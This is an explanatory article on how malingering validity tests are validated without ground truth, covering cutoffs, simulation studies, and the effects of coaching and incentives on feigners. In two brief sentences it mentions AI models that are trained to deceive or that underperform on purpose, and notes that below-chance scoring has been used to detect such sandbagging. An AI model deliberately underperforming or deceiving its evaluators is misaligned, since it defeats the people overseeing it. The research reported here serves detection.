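# How malingering tests are validated when nobody knows who is malingering: simulation, known-groups and differential-prevalence designs

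## Malingering indicators and the missing ground truth

Malingering is deliberately inventing or grossly exaggerating illness for an outside reward, such as compensation, a prescription or a lighter sentence. Psychologists who examine claimants, defendants and patients use tests known as validity indicators to judge whether reported symptoms and poor test scores are credible. Test developers must show that these tests flag people who are faking and not others, which is difficult because people who malinger seldom admit it. Researchers who try to detect deception in AI models have a similar problem, and often test their methods on models they have trained or told to deceive.

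Donders (2008), in *Traumatic Brain Injury*, describes a case from his own practice as a neuropsychologist. "Mr. Smith", aged 25, was suing over a bicycle accident some 20 months earlier. He had worn a helmet, the records did not clearly show that he lost consciousness, and a brain scan that day was normal. He complained of lasting trouble learning and remembering new things. Yet he held a part-time job, rode his bicycle in traffic, and got better college grades after the accident than before. One of the tests Donders gave him was the Word Memory Test, in which the examinee picks out words seen earlier. It looks like a test of memory but is very easy. Mr. Smith got 72.5 per cent right on the first trial, and Donders reports that adults with severe brain injuries, and even schoolchildren, do better.

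Donders concluded that Mr. Smith had made an inconsistent effort and had possibly magnified his symptoms. A second psychologist, "Dr. Jones", read the same scores as evidence of real cognitive problems and suggested stimulant medication and extra time in college examinations. He took Mr. Smith's recognition score on a different word-list test as a sign of good effort, and Donders grants that Mr. Smith got all 16 forced-choice items on that test right. Dr. Jones also testified that he had never heard of the Word Memory Test. The parties settled before Donders was due to testify, so nobody ever established whether Mr. Smith had faked anything. This account comes from Donders, who was hired by the defendant's lawyer.

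### Feigning, malingering and the two kinds of indicator

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines malingering as intentionally producing false or grossly exaggerated symptoms for an external incentive. Feigning means producing such symptoms intentionally, whatever the motive. In *Assessment of Malingering*, the forensic psychologist Rogers (2011) therefore separates tests of feigning from tests of malingering, and insists that an examiner evaluate the external goal rather than assume it. A person with factitious disorder feigns in order to be a patient, while people with somatic symptom disorders may sincerely report far more than a doctor can explain. Schroeder and Martin (2022), in *Validity Assessment in Clinical Settings*, add that patients in ordinary clinics sometimes produce invalid results with no apparent incentive. A failed indicator is therefore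 evidence that a result is not credible, but concluding that the person is malingering requires further evidence of intent and motive. A person who is malingering can also have a genuine injury and exaggerate it.

One of the two kinds of indicator, the performance validity test (PVT), checks whether someone is showing their real ability. The most commonly used PVT in North America, according to Schroeder and Martin, is the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM). The examinee looks at a series of simple pictures, then sees pairs of pictures and picks the one from each pair that appeared before. Most people with genuine neurological disorders can do this, though some with dementia cannot, so a low score usually needs an explanation other than memory loss. Psychologists also derive "embedded" PVTs from ordinary ability tests, for example from how someone repeats strings of digits.

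A symptom validity test (SVT) checks what people report about themselves. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)* (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2020) describes one with 75 true-or-false items. Its designers reasoned that people who feign tend to claim too many symptoms, or rare and extreme ones. The cutoff score is 14 in the English version and 16 in the Spanish version. Rogers illustrates a related approach with a question about whether a person's palms begin to itch before they hear voices. Each complaint is common enough, but hardly any real patient has the two together.

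The vocabulary is fairly recent. Older papers use "symptom validity test" for both families, and some authors still do.

Malingering tests matter for more than catching cheats. Schroeder and Martin cite a study of compensation claimants in which invalid responding accounted for roughly half of the variation in cognitive test scores, while education accounted for 11 per cent and an abnormal brain scan for less than 1 per cent.

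### Cutoffs and errors

An examiner turns a score into a verdict by means of a cutoff, the point beyond which the result counts as not credible. Two numbers describe how well a cutoff works. Sensitivity is the share of feigners whom it flags, and specificity is the share of honest responders whom it correctly leaves unflagged. The most detailed professional guidance on these figures is by Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (2021), in *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment*. They quote a meta-analysis by Sollman and Berry that put the average PVT at 69 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. Suppose 100 people take such a test and 40 of them are feigning. In whole people, the result looks like this:

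| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feigning | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Honest | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

Of the 34 people flagged, 28 (82 per cent) are feigning. That percentage depends on both the test and the base rate, the proportion of feigners in the group. If only 10 of the 100 people were feigning, the same cutoff would flag 7 of them and 9 of the 90 honest people, so most of the people flagged would be honest.

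Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The field has settled on a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent, which means a specificity of 90 per cent. One reason is that a false positive labels an injured person a liar and may deprive them of treatment or damages. Another is that a low false-positive rate can make a flag stronger evidence. Dividing sensitivity by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that someone is feigning. For the average test above, it is 0.69 / 0.10, or 6.9. An earlier meta-analysis found a sensitivity of only 56 per cent but a specificity of 95 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.56 / 0.05, or 11.2. Those tests missed more feigners, but their flags were stronger evidence. Sweet and colleagues also cite work that tried false-positive rates from zero to 15 per cent per test and found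 10 per cent the best. Passing proves little, however, because a test with this cutoff still misses some feigners. In the table, 12 of the 66 people who pass are feigning.

Examiners usually give several indicators, and each one adds to the chance of a false positive. If nine tests each had a 10 per cent false-positive rate and their errors were independent, 61 per cent of honest people would fail at least one (1 − 0.9⁹). Such calculations tend to overestimate the failure rates seen in clinics, partly because honest people's scores do not follow a bell curve. Still, Sweet and colleagues consider one failure in nine normal for a credible examinee, and give weight to two or more failures.

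Sensitivity and specificity describe a single cutoff, so researchers also report how far apart two groups are across all their scores. Cohen's d is the difference between the group means in units of the standard deviation. If honest people average 48 items right and feigners 38, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group, d is 2. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen feigner has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest responder. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and by convention 0.9 or more is outstanding. When both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, each statistic gives the other:

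AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, and a d of 2 to about 0.92. On the same assumption, a test with 69 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity has a d of about 1.8 and an AUC of about 0.90. PVT scores are usually skewed, so the conversion is only rough.

A large d does not determine where to put the cutoff. For the F scale of the MMPI-2, a 567-item personality questionnaire, Rogers reports an average d of 2.52 between feigners and genuine responders, the largest of any scale he lists. Yet researchers recommended cutoffs for that scale ranging from 8 to 30 raw points.

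### Why ground truth is missing

To calculate any of these statistics, somebody must have sorted the 100 people into the two rows of the table before looking at their scores. That requires knowing who is actually deceiving, which is called the ground truth, and nobody knew this in Mr. Smith's case. Examinees rarely provide it, because a claimant who confesses gives up the claim and may face a fraud charge. The few who do confess may also differ from malingerers who don't.

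A score below chance is the closest a test result comes to a confession. On a test of 50 items with two choices each, someone who remembers nothing and guesses throughout will get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5. The probability that a guesser gets 15 or fewer right is 0.0033, or roughly 1 in 300. This is the sum of C(50, k) / 2⁵⁰ for every k from 0 to 15, where C(50, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k items right. The conventional 5 per cent cutoff is 18 correct, since a guesser scores 18 or lower about 3 per cent of the time and 19 or lower about 6 per cent. Total amnesia cannot easily explain a score of 15, because a person has to recognise right answers to avoid so many of them. Sweet and colleagues therefore treat a significantly below-chance result as deliberate avoidance of the correct response, and as support for a finding of malingering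 when the examinee has something to gain. Researchers have since applied the same calculation to AI models that may be underperforming on purpose.

Few examinees score below chance. Mr. Smith's 72.5 per cent was well above the 50 per cent that guessing would give. In a survey that Rogers summarises, 188 neuropsychologists gave a median estimate that 1 per cent of their cases were definite malingering, though any such estimate depends on how strict the criteria are. In *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people examined for legal or compensation purposes, and found below-chance scores less often on the TOMM than on the other two.

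Even below-chance scores are open to dispute. A workshop handout from the AACN (2025) lists the explanations that a psychologist gave for such scores in a lawsuit, including pain, sedating medication, fatigue and upset about the evaluation, but not malingering. Most of these would make a person guess more, which would move the score towards 25 out of 50, but it is hard to see how they would move it far below that. Rogers raises a better objection. He mentions a dementia patient, with no legal case, who scored 0 out of 50 on the TOMM, which luck cannot explain. A patient who misunderstood which picture to choose could produce such a score. Rogers also quotes two earlier authors who held that below-chance scores establish motivated wrong answering but not conscious intent.

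That leaves the clinician's judgement. Sweet and colleagues review studies in which clinicians relying on their impressions alone did poorly at telling credible from non-credible presentations, sometimes no better than chance. Schroeder and Martin cite a comparison in which several validity tests used together were far more accurate than such judgement. But these findings themselves depend on some method of deciding who was feigning, because the clinicians' judgements had to be checked against it. In Mr. Smith's case there were two expert opinions, but an expert's opinion cannot serve as a neutral standard for a new test.

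### How researchers build the comparison groups

In a simulation design, researchers instruct volunteers to feign a condition and compare them with people who answer honestly, preferably including patients who really have the condition. The researchers know who is feigning because they gave the instructions.

In a known-groups design, researchers use other evidence to classify real examinees, such as litigants, as feigning or genuine. They then measure how well the new indicator agrees with that classification.

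In a differential-prevalence design, researchers compare the scores of two groups that they expect to contain different proportions of feigners, such as people who are suing and people who are not. They do not need to determine which individuals are feigning.

In such studies, internal validity depends especially on whether the groups differ in feigning and not in something else that also affects the scores. External validity is whether the result holds for other people in other settings. Puente-López and colleagues asked 201 university students to feign injuries from a road accident, offered them an extra point on a course grade as a reward, and compared them with real accident patients and other groups. To protect internal validity, the researchers questioned the students afterwards and excluded those who had not understood or followed the instructions. The patients were also about 13 years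 older on average, which weakens internal validity if age affects the scores. External validity depends on whether students feigning for a course point answer like drivers with an insurance payment at stake.

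## Simulation designs: volunteers instructed to feign

Puente-López and colleagues had students feign the effects of a road accident in return for a course point. Anyone who runs a simulation study, also known as an analogue study, must also choose who will feign, what they will feign and what they stand to gain. Much of the standard advice comes from Rogers, who recommends assigning volunteers at random to feign or to answer honestly, giving them standard instructions and an incentive, and checking afterwards that they complied. He also recommends comparing them with patients who really have the condition, and cross-validating the results by testing a cutoff on different people from those whose data were used to choose it.

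In *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery*, Becke, Tucha and colleagues (2023) had students fake attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on a series of ordinary ability tests. In *The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT)*, Omer and Braw (2021) tried out a new validity test on students who pretended to have lasting effects from a concussion.

### From recruitment to debriefing

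The volunteers are often students, because they are easy to find and will take part for course credit. Becke and colleagues recruited 247 psychology undergraduates at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, and Omer and Braw recruited theirs at Ariel University in Israel. Students suit studies of feigned ADHD especially well, because some students do fake it to get stimulant drugs or extra time in examinations. Volunteers do not always suit the role so well. Rogers questions a study in which veterans with an average age of 61 had to feign an injury from active duty, which would have been at least five years old and probably more than ten.

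The researchers then assign each volunteer at random to feign or to do their best. Apart from chance differences, the two groups should therefore be alike in memory, education and even traits the researchers did not measure. If the feigners score much worse, the instructions are the cause. Some researchers instead test the same people twice. *Detection of Malingering on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices* (Isler, 1997) describes a study in which 29 soldiers took a reasoning test both honestly and while faking, so that the researchers could compare each soldier's two scores.

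Next, the feigners are given a scenario. Omer and Braw's feigners played someone who had recovered from a concussion suffered in a car accident and had decided to fake lasting problems to get more money from an insurance company. Becke and colleagues gave their feigners a text about the benefits of faking ADHD and told them to fake it realistically. Of these students, 57 got nothing more, 53 also read the official diagnostic criteria, and 58 read the criteria plus a description of how psychologists assess ADHD, including what validity tests are and how they work. The coached students could not start until they had answered questions about the material correctly. Becke and colleagues pooled all three groups for the analysis because real feigners, they argued, also differ in how much they know.

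These students began faking as soon as they had read the material, and the session lasted about two and a half hours, but a real claimant may have months to prepare. Omer and Braw point out that examinees may have encountered validity tests at earlier assessments, looked them up online or heard about them from a lawyer.

Omer and Braw entered feigners who avoided detection in a raffle for 350 shekels, a little under 100 US dollars. Becke and colleagues gave course credit for taking part and mention no prize for fooling the tests. Isler put the typical incentive at about 50 dollars or less and cites one study that offered two dollars, whereas a successful lawsuit can bring in millions. Research budgets are small, and Rogers told Isler that a large sum might look like coercion. It is unclear how much the money matters, since at least one experiment that randomly assigned an incentive found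 no overall difference in how people feigned.

Researchers also warn feigners to be believable, because a volunteer who gets everything wrong is easy to catch, and a test that catches such people may miss a claimant who fakes more carefully. Omer and Braw told their feigners not to exaggerate enough to raise suspicion. Even so, four of them got only 1 of the 50 items right on the first trial of the TOMM, the picture-memory test. The order of the tests can also reveal to feigners that a test is easy. Isler describes an experiment by Bernard that included a test in which people see 15 items for ten seconds and then draw them from memory. The scores did not distinguish feigners from honest volunteers, and Bernard thought the feigners might have noticed how easy the test was because it came after several harder ones.

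Finally, the researchers check whether the volunteers followed the instructions. After the last test, Becke and colleagues asked the feigners how hard they had tried, how well they thought they had done and what strategies they had used. They dropped 17 of the 168 feigners for failing their checks. Omer and Braw had participants rate their motivation to follow the instructions on a seven-point scale and planned to drop anyone who scored below 4, but nobody scored that low. Dropping people means that the groups are no longer quite the ones formed by random assignment. It may also exclude volunteers who resemble some real malingerers, who may be just as half-hearted.

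### Healthy volunteers or real patients

Healthy volunteers who do their best are the easiest comparison group to find, and random assignment makes them a fair one. But this comparison shows only that people who feign an illness score differently from healthy people. The people a clinician tests already report an illness and often score badly, so the cutoff has to separate feigners from patients who are really ill.

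Becke and colleagues compared simulators with both honest students and patients with ADHD, and the choice of comparison group mattered a great deal on one test. In part B of the Trail Making Test, the examinee connects numbers and letters in alternating order as fast as possible. The simulators took a median of 33.0 seconds and the honest students 20.8 seconds. The slowest honest student needed 43.1 seconds, so a cutoff of 44 seconds would have had a specificity of 100 per cent against healthy people. But the patients took a median of 32.8 seconds, almost the same as the simulators. Letting nine in ten patients pass required a cutoff of 54.6 seconds, which caught only 21 per cent of the simulators. On another test, which involved drawing as many different patterns as possible in two minutes, the simulators did worse than the honest students but better than the patients.

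The same problem affects questionnaires. Psychologists convert MMPI-2 scores to a scale on which the general population averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Rogers reports that genuine patients with post-traumatic stress disorder average 87 on the test's F scale, with a standard deviation of 23, and that patients with schizophrenia average 80. A researcher who had tested only healthy people might think a cutoff of 80 very cautious, since it is three standard deviations above their average. But if the patients' scores follow a bell curve, that cutoff would flag about 60 per cent of genuine patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. Rogers regards a simulation study without a relevant patient group as fundamentally flawed.

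The patients also need to have the disorder that the volunteers are faking. In one study that Rogers describes, volunteers faked specific disorders on another questionnaire, the Personality Assessment Inventory, and the researchers compared them with 45 patients with schizophrenia, 136 with major depression and 40 with generalised anxiety disorder. The resulting formula classified more than 80 per cent of people correctly on cross-validation, a good result for this design, but only 60 per cent in a later known-groups study.

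### Feigned ADHD across a battery of tests

Most of the patients in the ADHD study came from the files of a specialist clinic in Karlsbad, Germany, and six were students who already had a diagnosis. The clinicians could not confirm ADHD in 16 of the 79 candidates. Becke and colleagues dropped four more who had failed the TOMM, one who had not completed it and one with other missing data, which left 57. They also dropped 13 of the 73 honest students, nearly all for psychiatric or neurological conditions, which left 60. The simulation group had 151 members after the checks.

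Everyone took the same eight computerised tests, which produced 21 scores. For each score, the authors found a cutoff that at least 90 per cent of the patients would pass and then counted how many simulators it flagged. The results for seven of the scores show the range:

| Score | Cutoff | Sensitivity (simulators) | Specificity (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective attention: wrong responses | 8 or more | 64.9% | 91.2% |
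| Vigilance: missed targets | 7 or more | 62.7% | 91.2% |
| Response inhibition: missed responses | 18 or more | 45.6% | 91.2% |
| Trail Making, part A | 27.1 seconds or more | 35.1% | 91.2% |
| Trail Making, part B | 54.6 seconds or more | 21.2% | 91.2% |
| Pattern drawing: different patterns | 12 or fewer | 6.0% | 96.5% |
| Task switching: loss of accuracy | 11 or more | 0.0% | 90.6% |

The scores that best separated simulators from patients came from tasks that demand sustained, careful attention. In the vigilance test, 900 squares appear and the examinee presses a button whenever one darkens, which happens 50 times. The median simulator missed 9 of the 50, compared with 2 for the median patient. The simulators seem to have overestimated how often people with ADHD miss things. They either had no such idea about task switching or did not act on it.

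The wrong-response score in the first row gives a likelihood ratio of 0.649 / 0.088, or about 7.4, close to the 6.9 for an average PVT. At a base rate of 20 per cent, which the authors consider reasonable for adult ADHD assessments, 65 per cent of the people this cutoff flags would be feigning. Counting suspect scores across the whole battery gave a similar result. Fewer than 10 per cent of the patients had five or more, against 58.9 per cent of the simulators.

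Because the students were randomly assigned, the simulators and the honest students differed only in their instructions, apart from chance and later exclusions. The simulators' worse scores therefore reflect deliberate faking. But sensitivity and specificity depend on the comparison with patients, and ADHD can't be randomly assigned. The patients had a median age of 32, against 19 for the simulators. Two thirds of the patients were men, against a fifth of the simulators, and the patients had three fewer years of education. Any of these differences could affect the scores. For example, if the patients were slow partly because they were older, the speed cutoffs may be too lenient for a student who is faking and too strict for an honest 60-year-old.

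The specificity figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because Becke and colleagues chose each cutoff so that at least 90 per cent of these 57 patients would pass, and then reported how many passed. For most scores, five failed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-positive rate is then 3 to 19 per cent, without accounting for the effect of fitting the cutoff to the sample. Becke and colleagues concede that they risked overfitting. Some of their reaction-time cutoffs needed three decimal places to reach the required specificity, and these may not work in another clinic. They ask for an independent validation, preferably on a large clinical sample.

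The researchers also could not be sure that the patients were honest. Of the 62 patients with a confirmed diagnosis who completed the TOMM, four failed. Becke and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 56 per cent and a specificity of 93 per cent for the cutoff they used. If all four were feigning, that sensitivity implies that about three more feigners passed and stayed in the sample. But if all 62 patients were honest, a false-positive rate of 7 per cent would also produce about four failures. Nobody can tell which happened. If feigners stayed in the sample, the true specificity is probably higher than the figure in the table, and if the researchers removed honest patients who happen to score badly, it is probably lower. The researchers concede that they could not rule out invalid results among the patients, although clinicians had looked for evidence of impairment in the patients' school, work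 and personal histories.

### The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test

Omer and Braw designed the Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT) to be hard to recognise as a validity test, because examinees who notice that a memory test is suspiciously easy may guess its purpose and do well on it. The examinee sees a series of patterns for three seconds each. Every pattern consists of four rectangles on a grid, one of them coloured. The examinee then picks each pattern out of a pair and learns whether the choice was right. The lists grow from four patterns to six and then eight, and this cycle runs four times with different arrangements of the rectangles, for a total of 72 patterns in about 15 minutes.

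The first experiment compared 33 feigners with 34 honest students. The feigners averaged 53.2 per cent correct on the MPMT and the honest students 73.3 per cent (Cohen's d = 1.60, AUC = 0.85). A cutoff of 54.9 per cent correct gave a sensitivity of 76.5 per cent and a specificity of 97.2 per cent, and a cutoff of 59.4 per cent gave 79.4 and 91.7 per cent. These sensitivities and specificities fit groups of 34 and 36 people, not the stated 33 and 34, so they are best treated as approximate. The first trial of the TOMM, which the same students also took, did better, with an AUC of 0.94.

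Participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, which were alike in age and education, so the gap of 20 percentage points shows the effect of telling people to feign. But the specificity describes only how often healthy students pass, because the study included no patients. The researchers accept that people with real impairments may be more likely to fail the MPMT than to fail easier validity tests. The scores support this, since honest, healthy students got only 73 per cent right on a test where guessing gives 50 per cent. The cutoff of 59.4 per cent flags anyone with 42 or fewer of the 72 items correct, which would include more than nine in ten people who remembered nothing and guessed throughout. A few dementia patients fail the TOMM honestly. Honest failures could be much more common on the MPMT, and only a study with patients can show how common.

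Omer and Braw also removed five people because of their TOMM scores. They excluded one, an honest student who got 58 per cent right, under a rule they had set in advance. They had no such rule for the other four, the feigners who got only 1 item in 50 right, but considered such scores unlike real feigning. That is debatable, since Greve and colleagues found below-chance scores in real claimants. The exclusions also weaken the main advantage of random assignment, because a score on an existing validity test then affects who counts as a feigner or an honest responder.

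The second experiment, with 39 feigners and 38 honest students, repeated the first without the TOMM. Participants rated their mental effort after every list. The AUC was 0.98. By the bell-curve formula, the AUCs of the two experiments correspond to d values of about 1.5 and 2.9, a very large difference for the same test with the same kind of students and instructions. Omer and Braw don't explain the difference. They also did not report how well the cutoffs from the first experiment worked in the second, so the cutoffs still lack cross-validation.

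They also found a pattern that might help to identify feigners. The honest students became less accurate as the lists grew longer, while the feigners' accuracy hardly changed, even though both groups rated the longer lists as harder. Psychologists call this pattern a performance curve. The researchers in Isler's example of the soldiers had used the same idea, subtracting a weighted score on the hard parts of the reasoning test from a weighted score on the easy parts. A small difference suggested faking, and the method had a sensitivity of 83 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. Omer and Braw think the feigners' accuracy may have started so low that it had no room to fall. A patient who guessed from the beginning would produce the same flat curve.

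The limitations they list include the healthy student sample, the possibility that some honest students did not try their best, and the doubtful external validity of simulation. They recommend further studies with patients, especially known-groups studies, before clinicians rely on the test.

### The case for simulation

Simulation is the only one of the three designs in which the researcher knows before testing who was told to feign, and can therefore count the feigners a test misses. In the ADHD study, 62 of the 151 simulators had fewer than five suspect scores, so by that standard they would have looked like honest patients in a clinic. Researchers who sort real examinees using other tests and records may put the most skilful feigners in the genuine group, and will then not count them as misses.

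The instruction to feign also does not depend on any test score, so it cannot overlap with the indicator under study. In known-groups studies, researchers often classify people with another validity test. If the two tests work in similar ways, they will tend to agree and to miss the same people. This overlap, called criterion contamination, enters a simulation study only if researchers use test scores to decide whom to include, as Omer and Braw did when they removed people for their TOMM scores.

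Still, some volunteers forget the instruction to feign, lose interest or fake only on the tests that seem relevant. The checks at the end are meant to identify them, but these rely mostly on self-reports from people who have just been asked to deceive.

The design is also inexpensive, and researchers can use it to drop poor indicators early. None of Becke and colleagues' simulators crossed the cutoff for loss of accuracy in task switching. Unless people who really feign ADHD behave very differently from students, there is little reason to spend years collecting cases of suspected malingering to test that score again.

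## Whether instructed feigners behave like real malingerers

Suppose Mr. Smith, the man with the bicycle accident, was faking his memory problems. He had a real accident to draw on, a lawsuit with money at stake and about 20 months to settle on a story. A student in a simulation study has a page or two of instructions, a couple of hours and perhaps a point of course credit. Critics of simulation argue that the two may not fake in the same way, so a test that detects feigning in students could miss it in claimants. The objection applies to much of the evidence, because most malingering research uses volunteers told to feign, according to *Malingered Mental Illness in Compensation Cases*.

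The most obvious difference is the stakes. A claimant who fails to convince may lose the claim and face a fraud charge, and a defendant may be trying to stay out of prison, whereas a student who fails in a study loses at most a small bonus. The student also has less reason to feel guilty or afraid, because the researcher asked for the deception.

Researchers assign people to feign at random, but real malingerers choose to feign and may not resemble the students used in these studies. Svete, Tindell and colleagues studied 1,300 people examined by a forensic psychiatry practice in Kentucky and counted failure on at least three validity scales as a sign of malingering. The odds of malingering were about twice as high among people without a college education, and also among people who met the criteria for mental illness in three or more diagnostic categories. Some of the second group may have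 been very ill patients whom the scales wrongly flagged. But if the finding is even partly right, many real malingerers have less schooling and more genuine illness than the students who stand in for them.

A genuine injury could make a feigner harder or easier to detect. Someone who has had a concussion may know which complaints sound believable. But real illness already raises scores on many validity scales, including the F scale of the MMPI-2, so a patient who exaggerates slightly could cross a cutoff that a healthy student would reach only by exaggerating more.

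The objection also applies to the honest comparison group. Researchers usually recruit patients who have nothing to gain from being ill, but the honest people examiners need to recognise are often in a lawsuit where an opposing lawyer questions whether they are telling the truth. That may change how they answer.

### Rewards, penalties and familiar scenarios

Rogers tested part of the objection himself in 1998. He and a colleague noted that forensic experts often relied on tests validated only on simulators, and they ran what they called the first study of how this threatens external validity. They had some of their 231 undergraduates feign major depression after reading an easy-to-understand description of it, while the others answered honestly. Everyone completed the Hopkins Symptom Checklist, a short questionnaire about psychological symptoms, and the SIMS, the true-or-false inventory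 of dubious symptoms, which was then new.

Rogers and his colleague varied three features: whether the incentive was positive (a reward for success) or negative (a penalty for failure), whether the scenario was familiar, and how relevant it was to the participants. They used a factorial design, in which different groups receive different combinations of the features. This design can show each feature's average effect and whether that effect depends on the others. There were 18 conditions, with an average of 13 people in each.

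Averaged over the other features, the type of incentive changed the SIMS results. Simulators with a negative incentive seemed to fake more selectively, claiming more bogus symptoms of depression but fewer symptoms unrelated to it. The familiarity of the scenario mattered by changing the effects of incentive and relevance. Each condition had few people, so these combined effects need replication before anyone relies on them much.

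Tests that rely on people claiming irrelevant symptoms may catch fewer real malingerers than simulation studies with rewards alone suggest. Real claimants have a great deal to lose, and if they respond to that as the students responded to a small penalty, they will stick to symptoms of the illness they are claiming.

The size of the reward seems to matter less. In *Varying cautionary instructions, monetary incentives, and comorbid diagnostic training*, Elhai, Butcher and colleagues trained students to simulate post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. In the first experiment, with 330 students, they varied how much the students were paid and whether the instructions included a caution about being believable. The caution affected all but two of the questionnaire's clinical scales, while the payment affected only one. In the second experiment, they trained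 some simulators to feign another disorder as well as PTSD, which made no difference on any scale.

This does not contradict the 1998 result, because Elhai and colleagues varied how much the students could earn, while Rogers and his colleague varied whether participants faced a reward or a penalty. Money may still influence malingering. Any two sums that a university can afford are close together compared with a legal settlement, so finding no difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of a large settlement.

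### Warnings and coaching

Real claimants may also come prepared, as Omer and Braw pointed out. Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching on the Structured Inventory*, tested how well the SIMS detects feigning by people who have prepared. They randomly divided 232 student volunteers from a Spanish university into five groups. All the groups read about a person who had developed anxiety and depression after a road accident. The symptoms had since eased, but the compensation process had dragged on. The person felt entitled to payment and decided to pretend that the symptoms were still severe.

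One group read only this scenario. A second also read about the usual symptoms of anxiety and depression, a third received a warning that an expert might detect them if they overdid it, and a fourth received both. The fifth learned in detail how symptom validity tests work. The researchers offered an extra course point only to students who completed the questionnaires according to their role, so there was a penalty of sorts as well as a reward. Eight students failed the checks on whether they had understood and followed their instructions, leaving 224.

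The comparison group was 58 patients being treated for anxiety and depression after a real accident. They had settled their cases, though almost half were still waiting for the money. The table gives each group's average scores on the SIMS and on the Beck Depression Inventory, an ordinary depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 63. It also gives the share of each group that each of two SIMS cutoffs flagged.

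| Group | SIMS average | Depression average | Flagged above 14 | Flagged above 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 22.0 | 23.7 | 89% | 78% |
| Symptom information | 18.6 | 22.5 | 98% | 89% |
| Warning | 19.0 | 16.8 | 82% | 59% |
| Information and warning | 19.7 | 15.1 | 80% | 69% |
| Coached on validity tests | 16.6 | 6.9 | 78% | 58% |
| Patients | 8.7 | 20.9 | 17% | 10% |

Knowing the symptoms did not help students avoid detection. Those who had read about anxiety and depression were the easiest to catch, which suggests that feigners need to know which symptoms to leave out. Warnings helped more, just as they had changed the scores in Elhai's experiment, and coaching on the tests helped about as much as a warning. With the higher cutoff, the SIMS caught 35 of the 45 students who had read only the scenario, but 26 of the 45 coached students. The researchers conclude that the SIMS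 is fairly resistant to coaching. That is generous for the higher cutoff but reasonable for the lower one, with which the SIMS caught 40 and 35 students respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

They also suggest using the lower cutoff when an examiner suspects coaching. This would catch more coached feigners but would flag 17 per cent of genuine patients instead of 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio for coached feigners would fall from 5.6 to 4.5.

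Coaching made the students too cautious to look like patients. The coached group averaged 6.9 on the depression questionnaire, far below the 20.9 of the patients they were imitating. A claimant who reported so little depression might get past the SIMS but still have trouble persuading an insurer to pay. Real claimants would presumably notice this, and they have more time than the students had to work out how to report enough depression to be convincing without being flagged by the SIMS. The experiment did not measure how many would succeed.

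Cohen's d alone would wrongly suggest that coaching made feigners easier to detect. The coached students differed more from the patients (d = 1.95) than the students who had read only the scenario did (d = 1.62), although the cutoffs caught fewer of the coached students. This happened because the uncoached students' scores were widely spread, with some extremely high, while the coached students' scores clustered just above the cutoffs.

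The genuine patients averaged 8.7 points on the SIMS, and 4.9 of those points came from the section on mood symptoms. The other four sections cover psychosis, neurological problems, memory loss and low intelligence. The focused feigners of 1998, who exaggerated only depression, would be raising their scores mainly where real patients also score high.

The type of test matters as well as the type of coaching. In *Detection of feigned ADHD in college students*, Sollman, Ranseen and colleagues (2010) paid 31 students to fake ADHD using information from the internet. The comparison groups were 29 students who had ADHD and had stopped their medication, and 14 students with no symptoms. The feigners easily produced profiles that looked like ADHD, and symptom questionnaires were particularly easy to fake. Performance validity tests, including the TOMM, gave promising results. So people who have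 never had a disorder can describe it convincingly, and a claimant's greater experience of symptoms may give little advantage on a checklist. It is harder to judge how badly a person with the disorder would do on a memory test.

### A lawyer's hint instead of an instruction

In simulation studies, researchers usually tell participants outright to fake. Fox and Vincent (2019), in *Types of Malingering in PTSD*, doubted that this resembles real life, where a lawyer is more likely to mention that damages depend on how badly the client has suffered. Their data came from a larger project on the effect of such a hint, which followed up an earlier experiment by Vincent and another colleague. In that experiment, a suggestion to malinger raised symptom reports slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

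The analysis covered 411 undergraduates, who were each asked to imagine having been in a car accident and to answer as that person would. All the stories described the same lasting problems, such as bad dreams, nervousness while driving and trouble concentrating, and none involved a physical injury. They differed in the reason for the examination. In one, a doctor had requested it after a lawsuit was over. In another, a doctor had requested it and there was no lawsuit, and in another, a lawyer had requested it for a current lawsuit. In the last story the lawyer also suggested that greater impairment would bring a larger award.

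The students took four validity tests. Besides the SIMS and the second trial of the TOMM, these were the M-FAST, a 25-item interview originally developed to detect feigned psychosis, and the Atypical Responding scale of a trauma questionnaire, the TSI-2. The percentages that failed each test were as follows:

| Test | Lawsuit over | No lawsuit | Current lawsuit | Lawsuit and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
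| SIMS | 61.9% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 78.1% |
| M-FAST | 32.4% | 38.5% | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| TOMM, second trial | 4.8% | 8.7% | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| TSI-2 Atypical Responding | 6.7% | 4.8% | 15.1% | 16.7% |

Failures were most common after the hint on all four tests, but the differences were small. *Diagnostic and Construct Validation of Symptom and Performance Validity Tests of Malingering*, a thesis from the same project, reports that across all possible cutoffs, only the TSI-2 scale was useful for telling the groups apart, while the SIMS, the M-FAST and the TOMM were not. Even for the TSI-2 scale, "useful" may be too strong. Applying the bell-curve formula to the published averages and standard deviations for the students who got the hint and those whose lawsuit was over gives an AUC of about 0.64 for the TSI-2 scale and between 0.57 and 0.61 for the other three tests. These figures are rough because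 the scores are far from bell-shaped, but all of them are low.

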